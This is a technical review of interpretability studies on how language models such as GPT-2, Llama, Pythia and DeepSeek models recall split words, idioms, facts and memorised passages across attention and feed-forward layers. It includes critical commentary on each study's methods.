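### Split words in Llama 2 7B

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter tested attention and feed-forward sublayers separately, using words instead of idioms. They took words that the tokeniser normally treats as one token and split them in two, such as "fo" and "lder" for "folder". They compared the model's vector at the second piece with its vector for the intact word, in layer 30 of 32 (counted from 0). A high cosine similarity means the model has put the word back together. For the best fifth of splits, the model's top prediction for the next token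 matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the worst fifth.

To isolate the effect of attention, the team built 6,409 pairs of words with the same second piece. For example, the model reassembled "po" and "or" as "poor" but failed with "err" and "or". Only the first piece differs, so whatever distinguishes the words must reach the second piece through attention. Copying the layer 1 attention output from the successful run into the failed one closed 53% of the gap between them, so the vector at "or" moved about halfway towards the one for "poor". No other single component had as large an effect.

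To isolate the feed-forward sublayer, the team used 6,254 pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" (successful) and "food" (failed). In these pairs, attention brought almost the same information into both runs. The layer 1 attention outputs had an average similarity of 0.95, and swapping them closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the layer 1 feed-forward output closed 53% of the gap.

Because the second pieces differ, the copied output in this result might carry only the identity of "lder" and no information about its combination with "fo". That is less likely because the feed-forward output in layer 0 should also carry the piece's identity, yet the team reports that no other single patch came close to rebuilding the word. Copying the output from another word that ends in "lder", such as "holder", would be a stricter test.

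The layer 1 feed-forward sublayer is also only partly responsible. Setting its output to zero at the second piece lowered the similarity from 0.95 to 0.78, and doing the same in layer 0 lowered it by a similar amount. Zeroing a feed-forward sublayer beyond layer 3 made almost no difference.

When the team multiplied the layer 1 feed-forward output by factors between 0 and 4, the similarity changed smoothly, with no sudden jump. The team argues that this rules out the sublayer looking up each word as a discrete stored entry, but it doesn't, because they scaled the output after the sublayer had computed it. If the sublayer had retrieved a stored vector for "folder", adding half of that vector would still move the residual stream part of the way, and the similarity would still rise gradually. A better test would be to change the sublayer's input gradually and look for a jump in its output.

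### How far does the comparison with idioms go?

An idiom resembles a split word in that its meaning belongs to the whole sequence. But while "or" means very little as part of "poor", "cake" in "piece of cake" has its own meaning, which the model needs to keep available in case the text is about actual cake.

The study tested ordinary pairs of words, such as "the cat" and "a cat", but not idioms. Copying the layer 1 attention output closed 6.2% of the gap for the ordinary pairs, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure, so being next to each other is not enough for two tokens to produce the strong effect. Idioms could fall anywhere between these figures, and running the same test on "hit the sack" and "fill the sack" would give some idea where.

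Idioms are also longer than two tokens. In Llama 2 7B, the residual stream at the last piece was enough to close 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words, layer 5 for three-piece words and layer 6 for six-piece words. The middle pieces passed on information about the first piece. Corrupting all the middle pieces lowered the similarity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. In "crying over spilt", "over" might likewise pass on information about "crying".

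The process takes more layers in GPT-2, the family used in the original idiom experiment. In all twelve models in the study, attention transmitted information and feed-forward sublayers combined it, but the number of layers this took depended on how the model encodes word order. Models with rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, took 1 to 5 layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position took 5 to 10. GPT-2 large, one of these models, reached the 80% mark at layer 7 of 36.

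GPT-2 medium was not among the twelve, but it encodes position the same way as GPT-2 large. If it also combines words gradually, that would help explain why the damage that Haviv and colleagues caused tapered off over about ten layers. Oh and colleagues found that idioms stood out in the first few layers of models that use rotary encoding, so the difference between the two studies may partly reflect architecture.

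### Neurons that respond to word sequences

If feed-forward sublayers recognise phrases, some of their neurons should respond to particular word sequences. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for such neurons in Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Most of their detailed results, however, concern single tokens. They counted a neuron as a detector for a few tokens if it was active at least 95% of the time that any of them appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity.

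The largest model had 5,351 of these detectors. One early neuron responded to "title" and raised the score of "holder", while another responded to "weather" and raised the scores of "patterns" and "conditions". These neurons connect a word to the words that usually follow it, a kind of link that Geva and colleagues could not find in early layers in 2020. More than 80% of the detectors also pushed the residual stream away from the token that activated them, which helped replace the current word with a prediction of the next one.

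A neuron that detects one token needs no information from attention. Voita and colleagues report the same overall trends for sequences of two and three tokens as for single tokens. Larger models have more specialised neurons, and the neurons in each layer mostly detect different sequences. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites these neurons, and circuits for two-word sequences in Pythia, as evidence that transformers track how often short sequences occur.

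*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) suggests that neurons are often less specialised than this. The researchers searched Pythia models for neurons that respond to compounds such as "social security" but not to either word when it is paired with a different one. For each of 21 compounds, they found many neurons that seemed to fit almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text the same neurons responded to many unrelated sequences. One neuron in layer 1 of the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

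The model can still tell these sequences apart by combining neurons. The summed activations of three neurons in the same layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination in the data. Sharing neurons works well for word sequences because only one sequence of a given length can end at any position, so two of them never use the same neurons at once.

Recall of an idiom might therefore depend on a small group of shared neurons, rather than on one neuron or thousands. This would fit the finding that GPT-2 medium could mostly do without its ten largest sub-updates after the first layer, since the group need not include any of them. This remains uncertain because both neuron studies identified the sequence neurons by when they are active, not by how removing them affects the model.

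### Giving the model a phrase table

Researchers can also study what early layers do by giving a model a separate component for the same job and seeing what changes. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), from Peking University and DeepSeek, did this in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* with Engram, a large lookup table of learned vectors. At each position, Engram uses the last two and the last three tokens to find rows in the table. At "spilt", it would look up "over spilt" and "crying over spilt" directly, so the model would not need several sublayers to assemble the phrase.

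The module then multiplies the retrieved content by a gate:

α = σ(q · k / √d)

Here q is a normalised version of the current residual stream, k is a normalised key computed from the retrieved vector, and d is the number of entries in each. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the retrieved vector doesn't suit the context, the gate is close to zero and the module adds almost nothing to the stream.

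The Engram paper illustrates the work Engram might save with a result from a 2024 study by Ghandeharioun and colleagues. When a model processed "Diana, Princess of Wales", its hidden state at "Wales" decoded as a country in layers 1 to 3, as a royal title in layers 4 and 5, and as Diana only in layer 6.

The team inserted a table at each layer of a 12-layer model in turn (counted from 1) to test where it helps most. Layer 2 was best, with a loss of 1.770, compared with 1.808 for the model without a table. Part of that improvement could come from the table's 1.6 billion extra parameters, but the comparison between layers is fair because the table was always the same size. Layer 1 was worse than layer 2, probably because the gate had too little context before the first round of attention. The benefit also shrank in deeper layers, which is consistent with the ordinary layers having already done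 some of the same work.

A larger comparison used two models, each with 30 layers and about 27 billion parameters. One had 5.7 billion of its parameters in Engram tables at layers 2 and 15, while the other used that many for additional feed-forward blocks. When Cheng and colleagues compared how the two models represented names, layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the other. Measured with the logit lens, the Engram model's early layers were also closer to its final predictions.

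They conclude that, with the table, early layers no longer have to assemble familiar sequences. This is plausible, but a similarity between layers doesn't show what the seven layers in between were doing. The logit lens result also depends on readings from early layers, where the method is least reliable.

The table seems to help by storing sequences. *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) tested whether it helps instead by giving the model a better representation of each individual word, much as the first feed-forward sublayer seems to do. The paper found that a table of single tokens contributed little.

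When Cheng's team switched off the tables in the trained model, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual questions but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. This shows what this model learned to put in its tables, but a model without them could distribute the same knowledge quite differently.

It is also unclear how much the tables contribute to idioms. Cheng's team shows gates opening on "By the way", "Princess of Wales" and several Chinese set phrases. But the model computes eight gates per token, and the team displayed the ones that best matched recognisable patterns.

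DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a released model with 40 layers. Its Engram memory has 196 billion parameters, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a page by the developers of vLLM, which is software for running language models. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the model's gates were small for function words and common phrases and large for rare names. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three pieces of "Pianoplayers". Gates were smaller for more frequent sequences in English, Chinese and code.

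Even in a model with a phrase table, a very common idiom might depend mostly on the ordinary early layers, while rarer idioms might rely more on the table. Testing whether the model can still complete "crying over spilt" with the table switched off would show how much it relies on the table for that phrase.

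## Is recalling a set phrase like recalling a fact?

A model that completes "The continent of Kuwait is" with "Asia" must have learned something about Kuwait, because the grammar allows any continent. If early feed-forward sublayers help supply "milk" after "crying over spilt", they might help supply "Asia" in much the same way. Researchers have studied the recall of facts in more detail than the recall of idioms, so if the two work similarly, much of the evidence about facts would also apply to idioms.

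### Facts in GPT-2 medium

Haviv and colleagues repeated part of their idiom study with LAMA-UHN, a set of fill-in-the-blank statements that leaves out the easiest ones to guess. They kept only the 17,855 statements that had the blank at the end and a single correct answer according to the dataset. These covered 22 kinds of relation, such as a person's native language. GPT-2 medium completed 786 of them (4.4%) correctly, compared with 44.7% of the idioms.

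The 786 facts showed the same two phases as memorised idioms, with the probability of the correct word rising steeply from about layer 16 of 24 (counted from 1). In the last two layers, however, the average probability fell from 0.62 to 0.21, which did not happen with idioms.

The team suggests that the probability fell because the prompts have several good continuations. "The continent of Kuwait is" could continue with "called" or "the" as well as "Asia". When they checked 100 prompts by hand, 82 had more than one correct continuation among the model's top five words.

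This explains why the final probability is low, but not why it was high two layers earlier, when the same alternatives were available. For the explanation to hold, the last two layers would have to spread the probability across those alternatives. The 18 prompts with at most one correct continuation in the top five could test this, because their probability should not drop. The paper doesn't report whether it does.

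The drop is some evidence that the two phases in the idiom results aren't just how any confident prediction looks. Memorised facts end at about the same probability as the Wikipedia extracts in the idiom study, but their probability still rises steeply from layer 16. However, the peak of 0.62 is a logit lens reading that the model's final output doesn't match, so the lens may exaggerate the rise.

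Facts also fit the two conditions for recall poorly. Besides the many ways of wording a fact, names in the prompt can make the answer guessable. "Federico López was born in" suggests a Spanish-speaking country to a reader who has never heard of him. The paper's own example of a memorised fact, "The native language of Jean Marais is French", also contains a French-sounding name. A model could also get some answers right by giving one common answer to every statement about a relation. Only 4.4% of answers were correct, so such guesses could make up a noticeable share of the 786.

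The team reports no knockouts for facts, so the experiment doesn't show whether these completions depend on early feed-forward sublayers.

### Building up the subject, then extracting the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested this with interventions in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They used GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), with layers numbered from 1, and about 1,200 prompts per model that it completes correctly. One prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". Here "Beats Music" is the subject, "is owned by" expresses the relation, and "Apple" is the attribute.

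In their account, early feed-forward sublayers add information about the subject to the vector at its last token, "Music". Attention brings information about the relation to the last position in the prompt, "by". In later layers, attention at "by" reads the vector at "Music" and extracts the attribute that matches the relation.

To find out when information reaches the last position, the team stopped that position from attending to the subject in several neighbouring layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the strongest effect in earlier layers. Some of the drop from blocking the subject is unrelated to facts, because GPT models rely heavily on the first token of any prompt, and that token often belongs to the subject. When the team left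 attention to the first token intact, blocking the subject lowered the probability by at most 40%.

They then used the logit lens to list the 50 top-ranked words for the vector at the subject's last token. Leaving out common words, they counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the list at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related words, which they call the attributes rate, rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers.

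Next, they set the feed-forward outputs at this token to zero in ten consecutive layers at a time and measured the attributes rate at layer 40. Zeroing early feed-forward sublayers cut the rate by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention sublayers cut it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed a similar pattern.

This is the closest parallel to the idiom knockouts, and it has a similar weakness. If the ten layers include the first one, the knockout also removes a sublayer that models need for processing ordinary words. In another of the team's experiments, later attention sublayers extracted the correct attribute at a rate of only 0.05 when they received the raw embeddings of the words outside the subject, but at a rate of 0.59 when they received the first layer's output for those words. Words such as "is owned by" contain no facts about Beats Music, so the first layer must be doing something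 more general there.

The 88% figure also measures how many related words the lens can find, not whether the model answers correctly. Even if "Avenger" and "Stark" disappeared from the list for "Iron Man", the model might still name the publisher.

The evidence that attention extracts the answer is more direct. For 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, the output of at least one attention sublayer at the last position had the final answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward sublayers. At the point of extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention did more than copy that vector's top word.

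In 30.2% of these extractions, the weights of an attention head alone linked the subject to the answer. For example, one head in layer 37 linked "iPod" to "Apple". Most heads with such links were in layers 24 to 45, so at least some factual associations seem to lie outside the early feed-forward sublayers.

### Newer models and backup routes

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined how many layers must process the subject before the model can answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers) on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They copied the subject's vectors from a chosen layer into every later layer, then looked for the earliest layer at which they could do this and the model still answered "German". Counting from 0, this was on average between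 layers 4 and 5 in Llama and around layer 8 in Qwen. This supports the claim that the model finishes building its representation of the subject early.

The team also searched for layers that the subject could skip. They replaced the skipped steps with vectors from a similar prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. Llama needed most of its early layers, and about two-thirds of its routes skipped none. In Qwen, 79% of routes skipped at least one layer.

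For about four in five facts, the search found another route to the right answer. These alternatives ended much later, around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. It's unclear whether the models normally use them. If they can switch to a backup route when an early layer fails, knocking out that layer will underestimate how much it normally contributes.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that the models store each fact across several layers. Their results show that recall usually takes several steps, but a layer can be necessary for recall without storing any of the fact. They also replaced the vectors entering whole layers, so the results don't separate the effects of feed-forward sublayers from those of attention.

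The relative importance of early feed-forward and attention sublayers may vary with the model. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models by zeroing sublayer outputs at the subject's last token, five layers at a time, and measuring how many of the model's top 50 words were related to the subject. Early feed-forward sublayers had the largest effect in most GPT models and in Llama 3.1 8B, while early attention was central in most Qwen models and in Llama 3.2 3B.

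The team concludes that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention sublayers. But attention also has to carry information from "Angela" to "Merkel" before the model can identify the person. Zeroing these sublayers might therefore stop the model from recognising the name, even if the facts about her are stored elsewhere.

Another of their experiments fits this reading better. They gave Qwen2.5 1.5B a corrupted subject, restored its hidden state and then corrupted one sublayer's output again. Corrupting the attention sublayer that had seemed most important reduced the restoration's benefit by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding feed-forward sublayer. Choe and colleagues argue that this test underestimates attention because information can bypass a blocked sublayer.

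*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that early attention and feed-forward sublayers worked together in a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The experiment corrupted the subject and measured how much of the answer returned when different components were restored. Restoring attention in layer 0 scored 0.24, restoring the feed-forward sublayers in layers 1 to 8 scored 0.78, and restoring both scored 0.94. No single feed-forward sublayer scored above about 0.03. This pattern resembles the usual account of phrase recognition.

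The early step may also depend on the subject appearing as text. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) compared text models with LLaVA-style models, which add image input to a text model. Factual recall in the text models involved early sublayers at the subject's tokens and later sublayers at the last position. Only the later sublayers were active in the LLaVA-style models.

Recalling a fact that changes over time takes a further step, because the answer depends on the year as well as the name. Cristiano Ronaldo, for example, played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studied such facts in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers copied the vector at the subject's last token from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another. This raised the score of the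 first year's answer, lowered the score of the second year's answer, and barely changed the scores of answers for other years. The subject's vector therefore already favours the right answer for the year in the prompt.

From the middle layers onwards, the last position also reads the year directly, and upper feed-forward sublayers use it to make the right answer more likely. The model used both routes for most prompts. So even if early feed-forward sublayers supply much of the information about a subject, later ones can help determine the answer.

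### Stock phrases and facts in the same model

An exploratory experiment on GPT-2 XL directly compared stock phrases with facts, using about 40 prompts. The prompts included strings such as ".co.uk" and the digits of pi, English stock phrases such as "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia", and facts such as "The capital city of Wales is called Cardiff".

The experiment used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The experimenter added random noise to the embedding of one token, such as "Wales", which made the correct answer less likely. They then restored the original vector at one position and one layer at a time. Restoring the vector at "Wales" helps as long as the last position still needs information from it. Once attention has moved that information, restoring the vector at the last position helps instead. The layers where this change occurs show roughly when the information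 arrives:

| Type of prompt | Layers in which information reaches the last token (of 48) |
|---|---|
| Strings such as ".co.uk" | 7–13 |
| English stock phrases | 15–22 |
| Facts | 25–35 |

The range for facts agrees fairly well with the 2023 study, in which blocking attention to the subject did the most damage in the middle and upper layers of the same model.

These ranges are provisional. The experimenter wrote the prompts by hand, and the model predicted the stock phrases more confidently than the facts, which could explain the difference in timing. The factual prompts also tended to have more words between the noised token and the end, though a few spot checks suggested that this mattered little. The noise was about five times as strong as in the original causal tracing work. Somewhat weaker or stronger noise gave the same pattern, but noise at the level used in that work gave quite different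 results for some prompts.

### One lookup or two?

A second retrieval step would explain why the transfer happens later for facts. In "crying over spilt", the model can recognise the phrase at "spilt", which is also where it predicts the next word, so it could promote "milk" immediately. In "Beats Music is owned by", the model builds up a representation of the subject at "Music" but makes its prediction at "by". Many facts are associated with Beats Music, so attention must also extract the right one later.

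The contrast is less clear for idioms such as "make a mountain out of a". The model makes its prediction at the final "a", but the distinctive word is "mountain". Early attention could gather the whole phrase at "a", or the model could begin to recognise the idiom at an earlier word and transfer the result to "a" later, as it does with a fact. Comparing idiom prompts that end in "a" or "the" with those that end in a distinctive word would help show which happens. If the first group relies on the later transfer, blocking attention in the middle layers should damage its predictions more.

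Models may also recall some facts as set phrases. A model could complete "Paris, the capital of" with "France" because it has seen those exact words many times, without first building up a list of facts about Paris. To avoid this, the GPT-2 XL experiment used factual sentences that rarely appear word for word. LAMA-UHN excludes answers that are easy to guess but can still include familiar sentences, so some of the 786 facts that GPT-2 medium completed may have been memorised strings.

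## Do long memorised passages depend on the same layers?

To reproduce a memorised passage, a model has to supply dozens of words in the right order, rather than the single word that completes an idiom, and each word it produces becomes part of the prompt for the next. It might therefore predict each word from the last few, as it does when completing an idiom. If so, reproducing the passage should depend on the early layers at every step, just as completing "crying over spilt" does.

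This is hard to test, partly because the standard test for verbatim memorisation requires every token to be correct. Suppose a knockout leaves a model with a 95% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others. It would reproduce 32 tokens in a row only 19% of the time, so slight damage anywhere in the network can look like a loss of memory.

The model can also predict some words of a memorised passage from its general knowledge of language, without relying on memory. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, estimated how common this is by training two copies of Pythia 160M (12 layers) from the same checkpoint, with new passages added to only one copy's training data. The other copy still predicted about 25% of the tokens that the first had memorised. Some of the passages consisted of randomly shuffled tokens, which are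 nearly unpredictable, so the share for ordinary prose is probably higher.

### An early attention head and rare words

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, looked for the weights involved in recalling whole paragraphs. They used GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 layers (counted from 0), and gave it the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 paragraphs from its training data. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 442 of them.

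The team then computed gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would change the model's loss on a paragraph. Paragraphs that the model had not memorised had larger gradients overall, as one would expect for text that it predicts less well. In the lower layers, however, the gradients were larger for memorised paragraphs, in both attention and feed-forward sublayers. (One figure caption in the paper words this the other way round, but the abstract and the main text agree.)

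Attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out. It attended mostly to rare words, such as "Washington" and "Subscribe". Rare words help to identify a text, so the head may help the model to recognise the paragraph. Changing one such word could prevent the model from recalling the passage. In one paragraph, "email" appeared about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt. Replacing it with a random token reduced the number of correct tokens by 45.

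A large gradient shows that recall is sensitive to a weight, but not that the weight stores the text. As a further check, the team fine-tuned the model to make the memorised paragraphs less likely while leaving other text unchanged. Adjusting only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients erased more of the memorised text than adjusting all the weights, and did less harm to other text. Adjusting a random 0.1% did not work. However, the team's activation patching pointed to different components.

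Huang and colleagues later found that this kind of fine-tuning leaves much of the text recoverable. After they applied it to GPT-Neo 125M, the model still matched an average of 23 tokens of each 50-token continuation. They also tried about 1,000 altered versions of each prompt. The best match averaged 36 tokens for prompts that started or ended at a different point, and 34 for prompts with a word replaced by a similar one. Taking the best of so many attempts inflates these figures, and some of the altered prompts included up to 20 extra tokens of the passage. Even so, the fine-tuning seems to have made the passage harder to elicit with the original prompt more than it removed the passage from the model.

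### Does the opening determine the whole passage?

If a model retrieves a passage in one step, every token of the continuation should depend on the opening. Huang and colleagues tested this in Pythia 160M with activation patching. Before the model produced each new token, they replaced the vector at one position in the opening, in one layer, with a vector from unrelated text. They repeated this for every position and layer and checked whether the model still produced the memorised token.

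The model still produced many of the tokens under all of these replacements, and the share that depended on the opening fell as the passage went on. Later tokens often depended on nearby grammar instead, such as a closing bracket on its opening bracket or an object on its verb. Where the text had no clear structure, tokens depended more on rare words in the opening, which fits what Stoehr and colleagues found. Pythia 6.9B showed similar patterns.

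We would expect this from a chain, in which recent words gradually take over from the opening as the cue. But the test can miss some dependence on the opening because it changes one position at a time. If either of two rare words is enough to identify the passage, replacing only one of them will have no effect.

The cue doesn't have to be exact either. Pythia 6.9B continued the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* correctly even when the prompt renamed the Dursleys "Slytherin" and moved them to number twenty-one, but not when it renamed them "Kingsley". For more than half of the tokens that depended on the opening, replacing vectors in the middle layers still changed the output, so the model seems to have used information from those layers too.

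### Which parts have to change during training?

Huang and colleagues instead restricted which weights could change during training. They continued training three versions of a partly trained Pythia 160M on text that included new passages. Only the feed-forward weights could change in the first version, only the attention weights in the second, and all the weights in the third.

When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, the version with frozen attention memorised about 40 tokens of it on average, about 80% of what the unrestricted version memorised. Everything new that this version learned must be in its feed-forward weights, so those weights can hold most of a passage if the model reuses the attention patterns it already has. The team concludes that feed-forward sublayers are strictly necessary for verbatim memorisation.

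The result depends on how often a passage is repeated, though. When a passage appeared once in every 50,000 examples, neither restricted version could memorise it. Memorisation at that rate required training both kinds of sublayer, or at least more trainable weights than either kind has alone. Attention was also at a disadvantage because it contains only 17% of the model's weights, compared with 35% for the feed-forward sublayers. Since the team froze or trained all layers together, the test can't show whether early layers matter more than late ones.

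### Tracing what Pythia learns, layer by layer

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (September 2026), Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues do distinguish between layers. They studied six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the 32-token verbatim test. They call a memorised passage "recited" if its continuation occurs more than five times in the training data, and "recollected" otherwise. For each model, they sampled 32 passages of each kind and 64 comparison passages that the model had not memorised. They excluded code and passages with internal repetition, because a model can often continue these without having memorised them.

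Their method splits up the change in a passage's loss during one training step. For a passage x, the change is

Δℓ(x) = −Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the amount the training step subtracts from weight i, and gᵢ(x) is the slope of the passage's loss with respect to that weight, averaged over the path from the old weights to the new ones. If the slope is 2 and the step subtracts 0.01, the change to that weight lowers the loss by 0.02. Because the total is a sum over weights, the team can add up the terms for one layer or one kind of sublayer. They can also split each uᵢ into the parts due to different training texts, which separates the effect of the passage itself from that of the rest of the batch.

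To compare passages, they measured alignment, the cosine between the slopes and the update. A positive value means that the update lowers the passage's loss, and a negative value means that it raises it. "Self-alignment" uses only the part of the update that comes from the passage itself. These are the results for Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers (counted from 0):

| Passages | Copies in training data | Self-alignment | Alignment with other text |
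|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | More than 5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative |
| Recollected | Up to 5 | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Not memorised | Both ranges | About 0.18 | Near zero |

On this account, the model learns recited passages most easily, but training on other text keeps overwriting them, so they have to appear repeatedly in the training data. Recollected passages are somewhat harder to learn, but training on other text doesn't overwrite them.

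A simpler reason why other text doesn't overwrite recollected passages may be that some of it supports them. When Huang and colleagues examined rare sequences that Pythia 6.9B had apparently memorised, 54% followed a template and 21% were variants of other texts. Most of the rest continued a pattern, such as a series of numbers. Eichin and colleagues filtered out some text of this kind but counted only exact copies, so their recollected passages could still have many near-copies in the training data.

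Both kinds of memorised passage had their highest self-alignment in the lower layers, where their loss was also most sensitive to changes in the weights. Feed-forward sublayers contributed the most of any component type, about twice as much as they did for passages the model had not memorised, though input embeddings contributed about as much as these sublayers for recollected passages. Overwriting of recited passages was also concentrated in low layers, 0 to 3.

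Pythia's first feed-forward sublayer receives only one token at a time, so it can't learn word sequences. The results are for groups of layers, so they don't show how much of the learning took place in layer 0.

Most of the learning happened early. The loss on recited passages diverged from the loss on comparison passages after 256 training steps, and the loss on recollected passages did so after 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training. By step 10,000, Pythia 1B could predict more than 80% of the tokens in memorised passages, nearly twice the share for comparison passages.

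For these measurements, the team simulated one training step at each saved checkpoint, with the passages inserted. They had to estimate part of the optimiser's state and leave out its momentum, the carry-over from earlier steps. The results therefore show how a model at that stage would respond to a passage, rather than what happened when Pythia saw it during training.

### Learned in feed-forward sublayers, erased through attention

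To test whether recall needs the weights they had identified, Eichin and colleagues set the most influential ones to zero. They left out the embeddings because removing embedding weights harmed ordinary predictions as much as it harmed recall. With about 0.002% of the remaining weights zeroed, Pythia 1B reproduced almost none of the passages, while its loss on the comparison passages rose by less than 0.1. Similar interventions worked in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

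Most of the removed weights were in attention sublayers, even though the feed-forward sublayers had contributed more to learning. Both results can be true because the learning result adds up the contributions of all the weights in a type of sublayer, while the removal picks out individual weights. Feed-forward sublayers could contribute more in total through a very large number of small changes.

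The way the team chose the weights also favours weights that many passages use. They added each weight's influence over all 64 memorised passages, so a weight that helps with every passage ranks far above one that stores part of a single passage. An attention head that brings earlier words to the current position, like the one that copies "Nobel" in the imaginary "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, could help with all 64.

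The team found such a head by removing heads one at a time in the three attention sublayers with the highest alignment. Removing head 0 in layer 0 left only 5 recited passages and 1 recollected passage extractable, out of 64 in total. The paper doesn't say which model these counts come from. Fewer than 64 were extractable to begin with, because 10% to 20% of the sampled passages had failed the test in the intact models.

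The finding covers Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. In models with 1.4 billion or more, the same search found no single head whose removal had this effect. Larger models may have several heads that serve the same function, or a crucial head in a sublayer that the team didn't search. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of 20 models, removing a head from the first layer likewise changed fewer memorised tokens in OLMo1 7B than in OLMo1 1B.

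It is also unclear how specific the head is to memorised text. Removing it raised the loss on the comparison passages by about 0.25, a 28% rise in perplexity. That is far from a collapse, but even a low error rate per token can make most passages fail the verbatim test. If about 55 passages were extractable at first, an error rate of 7% per token would leave about 6. A fairer comparison would count how many of the model's predictions change on text it hasn't memorised. If the head is specific to memorised text, far fewer should change there than on memorised passages.

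### Bypassing attention in late layers

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*. They argue that memorisation comes mainly from attention in late layers, while early attention supports general ability.

They tested two GPT-Neo models and four Pythia models, with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters. In one layer at a time, they made each position attend only to itself, so the attention sublayer still adds a vector to the residual stream but brings in nothing from other positions. They chose this over zeroing the sublayer's output, which they say makes the model produce gibberish. They then measured recall on passages that models of every size in the same family had memorised.

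Bypassing attention in the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B's 24 layers greatly reduced exact recall. The model's scores on tests of reasoning and language understanding hardly fell, and it predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as before. Results for the other models were similar, but the larger ones lost less of their recall.

Bypassing early attention also reduced recall to almost nothing, but test scores fell to chance as well and the model no longer produced coherent text. The experiment therefore shows that late attention is easier to remove without general damage, though it can't show that early attention is unimportant for memory.

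Menta and colleagues support their conclusion with a mathematical bound on how far a bypass can move the model's vectors. The bound is larger for a bypass in an earlier layer, because the layers above it can amplify the change. This explains why an early bypass might cause more harm, but it would apply to any text, memorised or not. The bound is only an upper limit, and it relies on treating each feed-forward sublayer as approximately linear.

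The strictness of the recall test may also account for part of the late effect. A model can still choose the better of two answers when its probabilities shift slightly, but a single changed token makes it fail the exact-match test. The number of individual tokens that matched also fell, but this measure is not much less strict, because after one wrong token the model may continue with a different text and miss all the rest.

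In a further experiment, Menta and colleagues bypassed attention in a quarter of the layers at once. Exact recall fell to nearly zero whichever quarter they chose, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that memorised passages depend mainly on late attention. Recall seems to need attention throughout the network, while other abilities seem to decline least when attention is bypassed in the last quarter.

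The team did not test feed-forward sublayers, so their results conflict more directly with claims about the importance of early attention heads than with Haviv and colleagues' claim about early feed-forward sublayers.

### Starting a passage and keeping it going

A model might use some components to start reciting a passage and others to continue it. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, tried to separate these steps in GPT-Neo 125M. They took 4,047 Wikipedia extracts that the model could continue perfectly for 50 tokens, and shortened each prompt until the continuation no longer resembled the original. At that point, a single token determines whether the model recites the passage. After "is a Polish weightlifter", for example, the model produces the memorised text if the next token is a full stop, but something new if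 it is "who".

For each step, the team then searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connections between components, that reproduces at least 85% of the effect of patching the whole network. The circuit for starting a passage had 141 connections, or 0.43% of the total. The circuit for continuing a passage after the decisive token had 14.

The starting circuit also controlled continuation. When the team patched it with activity from a prompt that led away from the memorised text, the model predicted the right next token 13% of the time instead of 97%, about the same as when they patched everything. In the reverse test, the 14-connection circuit for continuing a passage reproduced only 41% of the effect on the decision to start one.

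Lasy and colleagues conclude that circuits that can start recall can also sustain it, but that circuits for sustaining it can't start it. The second claim is too strong, because a larger continuation circuit, which also had 141 connections, reproduced 73% of the effect in the same test and 53% when the team patched in the opposite direction. Part of the contrast therefore came from comparing a large circuit with a small one.

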